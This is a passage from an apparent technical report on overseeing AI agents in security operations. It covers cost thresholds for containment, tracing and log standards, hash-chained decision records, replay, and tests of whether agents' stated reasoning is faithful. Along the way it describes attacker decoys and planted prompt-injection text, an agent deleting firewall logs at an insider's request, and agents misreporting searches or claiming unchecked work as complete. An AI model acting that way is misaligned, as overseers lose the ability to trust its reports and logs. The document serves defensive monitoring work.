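The formula leaves out the disruption from containing a real attack, because the SOC would accept that disruption in either case. It also assumes the person decides correctly after the wait.

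The costs in the following table are invented and could be in any currency. The last two columns assume a 32% probability that a flagged alert is a real attack, as in the earlier example of a queue with few attacks.

| Target | *F* | *D* | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 32% | Expected cost of waiting at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff workstation | 200 | 20,000 | About 1% | 136 | 6,400 |
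| Production server | 400,000 | 200,000 | About 67% | 272,000 | 64,000 |

The same verdict from the same agent justifies isolating the workstation at once but not the server.

The cost of waiting, *D*, covers only the damage an attack does during the delay. If the SOC can reach an analyst in minutes, *D* for the workstation might fall from 20,000 to 2,000, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. Faster recovery lowers the threshold. If a server outage costs 100,000 an hour and lasts four hours, *F* is 400,000. If the SOC can restore the service in half an hour, *F* falls to 50,000 and the threshold to 20%.

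An agent can also respond with a step milder than isolating the target. In their second scenario, Kang and colleagues describe an agent that locks out legitimate users across a company because clocks have drifted and login codes no longer match. They suggest milder responses, such as limiting the login rate or asking for stronger proof of identity. Suppose that slowing down file changes on the production server costs 20,000 if there is no attack and, if there is one, prevents half of the damage from waiting, or 100,000. The threshold for this step is 20,000 / (20,000 + 100,000), or about 17%. At a 32% probability of attack, the agent should slow the changes down and ask an analyst about isolation.

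### Where the calculation can fail

The threshold works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alerts it scores at 70% turn out to be attacks. A language model can give a percentage that isn't calibrated. A SOC can test calibration against past cases, but few SOCs have seen many attacks on production servers. If 13 of 20 past alerts with similar scores were attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, which is too wide to tell whether the server's threshold has been reached. This imprecision hardly matters for the workstation, because even a poor estimate is likely to be well above 1%.

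The costs are uncertain too. If the damage from waiting were 2 million instead of 200,000, the threshold for the server would fall from 67% to 17%, and the agent should isolate it at 32%. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents justify containment by weighing data security, availability and business continuity, and by predicting what would happen if nobody acted. These factors determine *F* and *D*, and a written account of them would help an analyst. But the people who own the service should set the amounts in advance, because an agent that has wrongly concluded that ransomware is spreading will also exaggerate the danger of waiting.

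The formula also treats each containment separately. In the earlier queue, 1% of all alerts were attacks, which is just above the workstation's threshold of 0.99%. A SOC that applied the formula literally would isolate a workstation for every alert before investigating. The help desk could not reconnect thousands of workstations at a cost of 200 each, so *F* would rise with every further isolation. A SOC therefore needs a limit on the number of automatic actions as well as a probability threshold.

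Attackers are a more serious problem, because the calculation treats false alarms as accidents. A low threshold lets an intruder disable workstations by imitating an attack on each one, and 500 false containments would cost at least 100,000. Planted text can have the same effect, as in Barnes's simulation. The evidence that triggers containment should therefore include something hard for an attacker to fake. A cap on containments limits the damage, but an attacker can use it up with decoys before the real attack begins. Once an agent reaches the cap, it should page an analyst and keep investigating.

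### Speed and caution

The case for autonomy rests mainly on how fast attackers move. CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout estimate is shorter than the 55-minute average wait in Kohgadai's survey. Elastic, which also has a commercial interest, argues that people cannot keep up with the volume of coming attacks. The basic point is sound, since approval does little good if it comes after the intruder has moved on.

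The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 55 minutes describe an ordinary queue and a SOC can page someone about an urgent containment much sooner. Speed is also a reason to use automation in general, not agents in particular. If the signs of ransomware are clear enough to justify action within seconds, a fixed rule can isolate the computer. Agents are most useful when the evidence needs interpretation, but they are also more likely to make mistakes then.

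In their May guidance, the Five Eyes agencies state that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices, tests and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work.

This advice is probably best understood as a limit on what organisations should hand to agents at present, with the guidance's other controls meant for systems that go further. Taken literally, it would rule out most SOC agents, including many that only read data, because security logs are sensitive. The same guidance also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes ones as well, which would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work.

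The Australian Signals Directorate's own advice is more encouraging. In its July statement, the agency only asks organisations to start with lower-risk uses, which is weaker than "only use". It also refers readers to the May guidance, so it evidently sees no contradiction between the two. Its guidance on AI in cyber defence, which directly addresses SOC work, leaves room for the narrow, preapproved and reversible actions described earlier.

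The documents are consistent if a SOC applies "low-risk" to each action rather than to the whole job of defending a company. Isolating an ordinary workstation could then count as low-risk if the SOC has approved the action in advance and can reverse it quickly, but isolating one that controls hospital equipment would not. This reading doesn't resolve the problem of sensitive logs, and a cautious organisation could reasonably deny its agents access to the most sensitive ones.

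For the production server, official guidance and the cost calculation can conflict. If the agent puts the probability of an attack at 90%, the expected cost is 40,000 for acting and 180,000 for waiting, but all the official guidance calls for a person's approval because the action has a high impact. A SOC should follow the guidance unless it has good evidence that about 90% of the cases the agent rates at 90% are real attacks. In the meantime, it can reduce the cost of waiting by keeping someone on call and by letting the agent slow the suspected attack down.

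Evidence of that kind takes time to collect and can become outdated. Elastic recommends starting with close oversight, relaxing it as good decisions accumulate and tightening it when performance drops. It also claims that trust can carry over to a new model if the SOC has documented its investigation method separately, though it would still check that the new model follows the method. *SOCpilot* found that the same policy text shifted two models in opposite directions, which is a reason for more caution. After a change of model, a SOC should return the agent to the advisory state and compare its proposals with analysts' decisions before restoring any authority to act alone.

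## Observability: recording what agents do

A SOC can compare an agent's proposals with analysts' decisions only if it records what the agent did. Observability means collecting enough data from a running system to work out what happened inside it. For an agent, the main record is a trace, which links the model calls and tool calls of one task in time order.

### What to record

A complete record covers six kinds of event. Memory here means notes that an agent keeps for later tasks.

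| Event | What to record | What it could show in the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model that answered, its instructions, input and output | When the model first called the renaming ransomware |
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments, and the result or error | Which server the agent told the EDR to isolate, and the EDR's reply |
| Data retrieval | The source, the query and the records returned | Whether the agent searched the change calendar |
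| Memory read or write | The note, its author and its date | An old note that treats all mass renaming as ransomware |
| Hand-off to another agent | The sender, the receiver, the message and the authority passed on | Whether an investigating agent's doubts reached the containment agent |
| Policy check | The request, the facts used, the answer and the version of the rules | Whether the policy service knew about the migration |

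Recording the result of a tool call is as important as recording the call. A poorly designed log can show "nothing found" whether a search returned no matches, was refused or timed out, so the trace has to record which of these results the agent received.

### How a trace joins the steps

Engineers call each timed operation in a trace a span. Every span carries the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A trace of the migration case might look like this, with letters in place of the long identifiers that real systems use:

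| Span | Parent | Start | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 03:04:02 | The containment agent starts work on the alert |
| B | A | 03:04:03 | The model asks for a SIEM search |
| C | A | 03:04:09 | The SIEM search returns thousands of renamed files |
| D | A | 03:04:31 | The model concludes that this is ransomware and asks to isolate the server |
| E | A | 03:05:10 | The policy service allows the action, because its rules do not mention migrations |
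| F | A | 03:05:11 | The agent sends the isolation command |
| G | F | 03:05:12 | The EDR isolates the server |

An investigator can see from the trace that the agent made only one search and never opened the change calendar. That conclusion is reliable only if the trace is complete, because a lost span would look the same as a search that never happened.

Span G comes from a different product, so the agent's software has to send the trace identifier and span F's identifier along with its command. W3C Trace Context is the common format for this. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an explainer from a database company, when an agent uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol without this format, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with nothing connecting them.

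### OpenTelemetry's field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give each kind of operation a name, such as `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `invoke_agent` for starting an agent. The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and, for the tool fields, from Greptime's explainer.

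| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent and its version |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session, which may include several traces |
| `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the model that answered |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the agent sent to the tool and what came back |
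| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | The source from which the agent retrieved data |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text that went into and came out of the model |

The two model fields can show that a provider has switched a hosted model to a different version, if the provider reports the version honestly. The agent's identifier is only text that the application supplies. A SOC can use the identifier from its registry, but the trace, unlike a certificate, does not prove the agent's identity.

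OpenTelemetry's spring 2026 list of operations has no entry for memory or policy checks. A SOC that wants both in its traces may have to define its own spans, such as span E here.

All these conventions are still at the "Development" stage, so field names may change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release on 21 August. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep sending the old format unless someone changes a setting. Two agents in the same SOC could therefore record the same information under different names. The SOC should pin the version it uses and retest its detection rules after every upgrade, because a rule that searches for the wrong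 name finds nothing and raises no error.

### Agents in security log formats

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) similarly standardizes security logs, so that a SIEM can search events from different products in the same way. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 of March 2026 added an `ai_operation` profile, a set of extra fields for existing event types. The fields describe the model and the messages, including how much text the model processed. In lmodel's unofficial rendering of the next version, the profile applies to API calls, database activity and running programs.

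Support for AI agents themselves is more limited. OCSF's "Agent" object refers to sensor software such as an EDR program, so an analyst who searches for agents may get a list of EDR sensors. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, proposes a workaround in its Agent Observability Standard. The standard records an agent's tool call as an ordinary API event and enters the agent in the user field, with the type "AI Agent".

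Large vendors have also written their own formats. Microsoft has an Agent Event schema for its Sentinel SIEM that covers model calls, tool use and messages between agents. Google Cloud's *AiType* separates models, agents and tools, and its example of an agent is one that investigates security incidents. For now, a SOC with products from several vendors will have to translate between formats. According to AWS, the OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have begun working together to bring the two kinds of data together.

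### Checking the trace against other logs

An agent's own software usually writes its trace, so a fault or an intruder in that software can make the trace inaccurate. A SOC needs a second record from systems that the agent cannot edit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs. In one of their hypothetical examples, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

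| Entry in the agent's trace | Independent log | A mismatch to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolated one server | EDR log | The EDR isolated two |
| The agent obtained one token for the task | Authorisation server's log | The server issued a second token that the trace does not mention |
| The agent read one set of cloud files | Cloud provider's access log | The same identity also read other files |

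The comparison should run in both directions. Starting from the trace, the SOC checks that each recorded action happened. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions of agents that write software. In 40 of 3,548 cases (1.1%), the agent requested a file change that never succeeded, and a monitor that logged only requests would have shown all 40 as done. In a SOC, such an error could leave an infected server connected while the trace lists it as isolated.

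An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. The coding agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, and for 186 of them (58%) no test or other check ran between the last edit and the mark. That work may have been correct, but it was unconfirmed when the agents marked it complete. A SOC agent that reports a server as contained should have to quote the EDR's current status for that server.

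The SOC checks the independent log for actions that have no trace. Suppose the EDR log lists 100 isolations by the containment agent in a month, but only 97 have traces. Someone who stole the agent's credential could have carried out the other three, because a thief would have no reason to send traces to the SOC. The three isolations could also come from an unregistered copy of the agent or from a monitoring fault.

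Most mismatches will probably have ordinary causes, such as a delayed log, a fast clock or a command the software sent twice. The SOC can wait a few minutes for late entries before raising an alert. The comparison would also miss cases like the migration, where the trace and the EDR log would agree because the agent did exactly what it reported.

### Where agents are hard to see

Matching is harder when a vendor hosts the agent. The SOC can see what the agent does in the company's own SIEM and EDR, but it has access to the model calls and the agent's memory only if the vendor exports them. Demanding that export, with trace identifiers, is easiest before signing the contract.

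A monitoring gateway on the network can miss what agents on an analyst's laptop do. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) explains that Model Context Protocol tools can run either on a remote server or as a program on the same computer as the agent. In the second case, the exchange between agent and tool never crosses the network, so the gateway can't record it. The EDR on the laptop may record that the program started, but not what the agent asked it to do.

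Some products record every action that reaches them through an integration under a shared service account. If such a product does not support separate credentials but has a comment field, the agent's software can write the trace identifier there.

Without a shared identifier, the SOC has to match events by target and time. This works fairly well for an isolation command, which the EDR should log within seconds, but badly for work that one agent leaves for another. Khan and Kumar K S compared file contents and linked 24 pairs of coding sessions in which one session reused what another had produced. The median gap between paired sessions was 8.8 days, and a rule that matched sessions within ten minutes of each other found only six of the pairs.

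Long-running work can also span more than one trace. For example, when an analyst resumes an agent's investigation the next morning, a new trace starts, and the conversation identifier links it to the earlier one. OpenTelemetry requires this identifier only when it is available, while Honeycomb, a monitoring product, requires it on every span in a conversation.

Sampling, which means keeping only some traces to save money, deliberately leaves gaps in the record. If a SOC keeps a random 10% of traces and an agent misbehaves in three runs, the chance of having at least one of them on record is about 27%. The SOC might prefer to keep every trace that contains a containment action, but it can't identify those traces at the start of a run, before any such action has happened. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span because sampling may depend on them,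 including the operation, the model and the server's address, but not the agent's identifier. A SOC that has to sample should therefore decide which traces to keep after the runs have finished.

### How much data this produces

Most SOCs probably do not need to sample at all. Suppose that agents carry out 500 investigations a day, each with 40 calls, and that each call produces 20 kilobytes of data:

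500 × 40 × 20 kB = 400,000 kB = 400 MB a day

That is about 146 gigabytes a year, which is small next to the logs that a large company's SIEM already stores.

The estimate assumes that the SOC stores each piece of text once. A language model usually receives the whole conversation again with every call, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history that the model received. If all 40 calls were model calls that each added 20 kilobytes, and each record repeated everything before it, the last record would hold 800 kilobytes. One investigation would take up 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 16,400 kilobytes, and 500 investigations a day would take up 8.2 gigabytes. Storing only the new text at each step avoids this twentyfold increase. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents' logs are often large and repetitive.

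### Secrets and personal data in traces

The sensitivity of the text is therefore a stronger reason to limit recording than cost is. A SOC agent reads employees' emails, login histories and web addresses, and a full trace copies whatever the agent reads. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 coding sessions, spread over 1,326 records. Only 208 were high-confidence matches, and these were repeated copies of five distinct tokens. After such a leak, replacing the credential is safer than trying to find every copy.

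OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. Greptime describes two ways to include it. The text can go in the span itself, where everyone with access to the traces can read it, or in separate storage with its own access rules and deletion dates, with a link in the span. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend separate storage for sensitive data or large volumes.

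Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that goes further and stores no content. Its log can also reveal later tampering, and it takes up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts. At that ratio, the 400 megabytes would shrink to 80. But an investigator could see only that an agent had read a log entry, not the instruction planted in it, and prompt injection is one of the main things a SOC has to find.

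Separate storage seems the better choice for a SOC. The SOC can then keep the span data for every run, while restricting the text to a few investigators and deleting it sooner. Software should remove credentials before it stores anything; the prototype replaces them with labelled placeholders. If the SIEM already holds the evidence for long enough, the trace can point to those records instead of copying them. The SOC should also treat stored text as hostile, because a second agent that reads old traces could follow the same planted instruction as the first.

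### Detecting unusual behaviour

At 20,000 calls a day, nobody can read every trace, so software has to pick out the ones that need attention. The simplest method is a fixed rule. A SOC could raise an alert whenever the EDR isolates a computer without a matching policy check, or whenever an agent calls a tool that its registry entry does not list. Such rules are easy to explain and test, but they catch only problems someone anticipated.

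Monitoring software can build a baseline of an agent's normal behavior, such as how many searches it makes or how much data it reads, and flag large departures. *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, an article by Baez for the SIEM vendor Splunk, gives examples including first use of a tool, activity at unusual hours, repeated policy refusals and data sent to a new destination.

Several of these signals need adapting for a SOC. An agent that responds to alerts works at any hour, so activity at 3 a.m. means little. It also does its most unusual work during a real attack, when false alarms about the agent would be most disruptive. An alert on every new target would be useless for a containment agent, because most infected laptops are ones it has never isolated before. The agent's first action against a new kind of target, such as a production server, is a more useful signal. Each new version of the agent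 changes what is normal, so the SOC has to rebuild the baseline.

Baez suggests adding weak signals into one risk score. For example, if a new tool, a request for wider permissions, access to sensitive data and a new destination each added 20 points, and an analyst investigated at 70, three signals would not raise an alert but four would. This reduces noise, but an agent that does one very harmful thing would score only 20, so serious actions need their own fixed rules.

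These methods probably would not have caught the agent in the migration case, because it used its usual tools, had permission and touched one server. At most, an alert on new kinds of target might have fired, perhaps after the outage had begun.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules and baselines that trigger alerts or pause the agent. Neither they nor Baez gives a measured detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a SOC cannot tell from their advice how well these measures work. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of 20,000 daily calls would produce 20 false alarms a day, or about 600 for every real case if there were one real case a month.

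A SOC can measure its own miss rate by running drills. A test agent calls an unlisted tool, or isolates a spare computer without sending a trace, and the SOC counts how often an alert follows. Even if all 20 drills trigger an alert, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because a month of ordinary work supplies about 600,000 calls.

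## Decision records: reconstructing why an agent acted

A complete trace of the migration case lists a log search, a policy check and an isolation command, but not why the agent took the renaming for an attack. For that, the SOC needs a decision record, which stores the evidence the agent saw for one decision, along with the versions in force, the authority it used, the action it took and the result.

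### Why a list of actions is not enough

An agent can take the same action for different reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes the same tool calls in two runs while diagnosing database failures. In one run, it checks whether a server accepts connections because it plans to test each layer of the system in turn. In the other, it makes that check because it spotted a code in the error message.

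A SOC needs to know why an agent acted to decide what to fix. A list of actions would look the same whether the agent isolated a server because it mistook a migration for an attack or because an attacker had planted an instruction in a file name. In the first case, the SOC should connect the agent to the change calendar. In the second, it should change how the agent handles untrusted data.

Automated research computing has a similar problem. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), conventional records can show that one task used another task's output, but not why the workflow took that path. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) distinguishes the facts that governed an action from those the agent only retrieved. For example, an agent that ran 25 searches may have based its verdict on two of them.

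### A record of the migration decision

A decision record for isolating the server might look like this. The details are invented, and freezing the service account would have its own record.

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Endpoint alert 48213: mass renaming on application-server-12 | EDR |
| Evidence retrieved | SIEM search 7, with a hash of its result | Gateway between agent and tools |
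| Evidence missing | Change calendar: never opened. Server's owner: never looked up. Second sign of ransomware: never sought | Gateway, using the SOC's checklist |
| Versions | Agent 7, exact model version, instructions 12, action policy 31 | Agent's software and policy service |
| Options considered | Isolate the server; page an analyst (rejected as too slow) | Model |
| Confidence | 93% | Model |
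| Authority | Agent's standing permission to isolate computers; the policy service allowed the command at 03:05:10 | Authorisation server and policy service |
| Action | Isolate application-server-12, sent at 03:05:11 | Gateway |
| Result | Server isolated at 03:05:12; customer service down | EDR and service monitoring |
| Override | Analyst reconnected the server at 03:52 | EDR |

The agent cannot fill in the row on missing evidence alone, because it cannot list a source it never considered. The SOC therefore has to write a checklist of evidence for each kind of action. For isolating a production server, the list could include the change calendar, the server's owner and a second sign of ransomware. Software outside the model compares the list with the agent's tool calls and records whether each search found something, found nothing or was refused, or whether the agent never searched.

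A trace also shows that the agent skipped the calendar, but only to an investigator who thinks to look for a missing step. With a field for missing evidence, the SOC can search a year of records and count the isolations that went ahead without a calendar check, before any of them causes an outage.

The record is even more useful when read with the agent's registry entry, which doesn't list the change calendar among its tools. A better model with the same tools could not have checked for a migration either, so the SOC should give the agent access to the calendar before considering a different model.

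The record in Vispute and Kadam's design also identifies the step that ruled out each option the agent rejected. In their worked example, the database agent rejects a network fault because "all nodes" were "reachable", and cites its first step as evidence. But in that step the agent only looked up the database's network addresses, which does not test whether any machine responds. A reviewer who follows the reference can quickly spot the mismatch.

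The authority field should go further back than the last agent in a chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each record include the full delegation chain, the policy clauses behind the decision, and a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out its instruction. Kang and colleagues want every command linked to the versions of the model, instructions, policy, plug-ins and playbook that produced it. Without a record of those versions, the company could not tell whether a later agent still has the same fault.

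In a decision record, only the options considered and the confidence have to come from the model. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its command named Ashburn. They therefore use separate software to intercept the tool calls and score how well the agent's account matches them. They tried their records only in a preliminary deployment and left the full evaluation for later, so the benefits are still largely inferred from the design.

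### Making later changes visible

An intruder or an embarrassed employee may want to alter the record after an outage. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A tamper-evident log is a more modest goal, since it reveals changes without preventing them. A hash chain is one common way to build such a log.

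A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry together with the previous hash:

hash*ᵢ* = SHA-256(hash*ᵢ*₋₁ followed by entry*ᵢ*)

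For the migration case, part of the chain could look like this:

| Entry | Content | What its hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The SIEM search returns thousands of renamed files | Entry 1 and a fixed starting value |
| 2 | The agent never opened the change calendar | Entry 2 and hash 1 |
| 3 | The EDR isolates the server | Entry 3 and hash 2 |

Suppose the engineer who forgot to connect the calendar changes entry 2 to "no approved change found". The entry no longer matches hash 2. If the engineer calculates a new hash 2, the stored hash 3 is wrong because it depends on the old one. Removing an entry from the middle, adding one or swapping two also breaks the chain.

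Khan and Kumar K S tried this on a log of 42,398 events from their 45 coding sessions. They altered one event in the middle, and the check detected the change. Verifying the whole chain took about a third of a second, so verification time is not a good reason to omit the chain.

However, their test did not require a determined attacker. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 2, recalculate every later hash and produce a valid chain. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

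The SOC can detect both if it keeps copies of the latest hash where the log's administrators cannot change them, for example with another team. Each copy protects only the entries logged before it, so if the SOC sends one every hour, on the hour, someone could rewrite the 03:05 entries without detection until 04:00. Sending a copy after every containment action closes most of that gap. For high-impact agents, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, which carries records to the store but gives the agent no path back to change them.

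Chaining the records does not reveal an unrecorded event. If the agent's software crashed before it recorded the isolation, the entries on either side would still link correctly. The SOC would find the gap only by comparing the chain with an independent record, such as the EDR's log. A chain also protects entries that were false when written.

Deleting personal data, such as an employee's email, from a chained entry breaks the chain, which is another reason to store the text separately and keep only its hash in the entry. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for analysing safety hazards that takes a similar approach, by default storing only hashes of what the model received and returned. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy is the original, but cannot recover the text from the hash if nobody kept a copy.

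### Measuring how complete the records are

Kang and colleagues propose a measure called evidence completeness:

evidence completeness = required items available at the time of the incident / all required items

The items include alerts, model and policy versions, confidence scores, possible actions, commands and overrides. A case passes at 0.95 or above by default, though an organisation can choose another threshold. In the example, which has ten fields, one missing field would lower the result to 0.90 and the case would fail. A case with 20 items would still pass with one missing. All items count equally, so a missing isolation command lowers the result no more than a missing confidence score.

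In Kang and colleagues' review, the migration case passes on evidence completeness even though the agent had no information about the change. Evidence completeness measures whether the SOC kept the items on its own list, not whether the agent looked in the right places. A SOC could add the change calendar to its list, but if the list has 20 or more items, a case could still pass without the calendar. Items that can decide a case should therefore be mandatory, whatever the overall score.

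Records can also disappear before anyone needs them. Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 records by default, plus any that someone marks for keeping. In a SOC with 100 alerts a day, 50 records cover about half a day's work. Long investigations can also lose part of their record. Only six transcripts in Khan and Kumar K S's sessions were longer than 2 megabytes, but a viewer that reloaded at most 2 megabytes of each transcript after a restart would have lost up to 48% of all the data.

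Khan and Kumar K S also looked for evidence that agents had checked their code edits. In 224 of 893 exchanges in which an agent edited code (25%), their software found no test or other check after the last edit. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated the share at 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that did take place. More often, the agent ran the changed program.

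The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the software put the unverified share at 42%, which was too high because it missed several common kinds of check. A SOC that calculates evidence completeness automatically could make an equally large error, so it should check a sample by hand.

The sessions came from one developer using one coding product, and the same developer did the manual checking. The software also recorded only that a check had run, not whether the code passed. The exact share is therefore weak evidence about SOC agents, but a decision record with a separate field for the result would expose the same kind of gap.

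### Why a rerun may turn out differently

Running the agent again on the same alert may not reproduce its decision, partly because a language model's output varies. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects each word choice, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at zero. Rounding in the model's calculations depends on how many requests the provider processes together, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Some recent models do not accept a temperature setting.

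Small variations add up over an investigation. If each of an agent's 40 calls has a 99% chance of leading to the same next step as before, the whole run has about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of taking the same path.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much two models' answers varied. With higher temperatures or slightly altered prompts, nearly every run gave a unique answer. The prompts were short, and the tests did not include the closed models that many SOC products use. Differently worded answers can also contain the same verdict, and the verdict is what matters to a SOC.

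Providers also update or withdraw their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, treats a rerun one month later as a new experiment. The data changes too. By the next morning, the migration has finished and the server has different files.

A company that runs its own model has more control over whether a replay matches the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replays from a local model that used a fixed random seed and handled one request at a time. A busy SOC would probably process many alerts together, which could make replays vary again.

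### What stored inputs and outputs still allow

The SOC can learn a lot without reproducing the original run. If it has stored the inputs and outputs of the model and the tools, it can choose which parts to rerun.

| What runs again | What the SOC can learn about the migration case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What the agent had read when it asked to isolate the server | Cannot test a change |
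| The policy service, with the model's recorded output | Whether a new rule would have stopped the command | Does not test the model |
| A model, with the tools' recorded results | Whether a newer model would also see ransomware | Has no results for searches the old agent never made |
| Everything, on live systems | What the agent would do today | The server and its data have changed |

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that replays chosen parts of an agent's run from the record and executes the rest with new code. They tested it on six recorded failures. In all six, the replay test failed with the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard. It also passed after harmless changes. A full replay called no model and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The trial was small and used simulated models, but the method suits a SOC that wants to check that an update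 hasn't brought back an old mistake.

Vispute and Kadam's "mock replay" gives a new model the tool results from an old investigation. In the migration case, a new model's best step would be to search the change calendar, but the record contains no result for that search. The SOC would have to add the calendar entry by hand. The SOC would do better to save a copy of every source on its checklist whenever an agent takes a high-impact action, including sources the agent didn't open.

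The word "replay" can also mean only rebuilding summaries from a log, which is much weaker than running a model again. Khan and Kumar K S report that two replays of their log gave identical results, but both replays were of this weaker kind.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a perfect recording contains only the reasons the model wrote down. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may make up a coherent story afterwards, or write plausible reasons with no content. They compare its notes to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported but still useful. The comparison is only partly fair, because a colleague can question the doctor later about what happened, while a model can only generate a new explanation.

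*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests even though nobody had planted misleading hints. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models acknowledge what influenced their answers. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the wrong answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

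The models switched in 10,276 cases that the judge could assess, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Similarly, a SOC agent that retrieves from memory its earlier verdict on a server may repeat that verdict and then give other reasons for it.

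These percentages depend on the judging method. A different method, which first searched for key phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The questions were also unlike security work, and the hints were fairly blatant. The results are therefore better evidence that models often leave out what influenced them than of how often a SOC agent would do so.

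Where the SOC looks for the reasons also matters. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the models' working text in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. If a provider hides the working text, or a SOC stores only the final explanation, the record may omit the real reason even though the model wrote it down. A SOC should therefore include the working text in the export it demands from a vendor. That text may become less informative, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

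### Changing one piece of evidence

A SOC can also test an agent's stated reason by changing one piece of evidence, rerunning the stored case and checking whether the verdict changes. If an agent isolated a server because of mass file renaming, it should reach a different verdict when the renaming is removed from the logs.

In other fields, verdicts often stay the same after such changes. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open-weight models decide legal questions and name the statute or precedent behind each verdict. The models named the right statute or precedent in 66.7% to 100% of answers. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on one set of questions and in 30% to 76.7% on the other three sets.

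*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar test of systems that match patients to clinical trials. The researchers altered patient records so that a system's stated reasons for rejecting a patient no longer applied. The best of the conventional language-model systems changed its decision in 65% of cases. In the rest, the stated reasons apparently did not fully explain the rejection.

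Conversely, evidence can change a verdict without appearing in the stated reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed one news article at a time from the material a forecasting model had read. In 460 cases, the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. An investigator who read only the reasoning would not have known that the article mattered.

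The research closest to a SOC's work is about money-laundering alerts. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a system that retrieved evidence before answering scored 0.57 on a faithfulness test that removed evidence. The full system, which also checked its explanations against altered cases, scored 0.76. This suggests that a SOC could use such tests to improve an agent as well as investigate it, though nobody appears to have shown this for security alerts.

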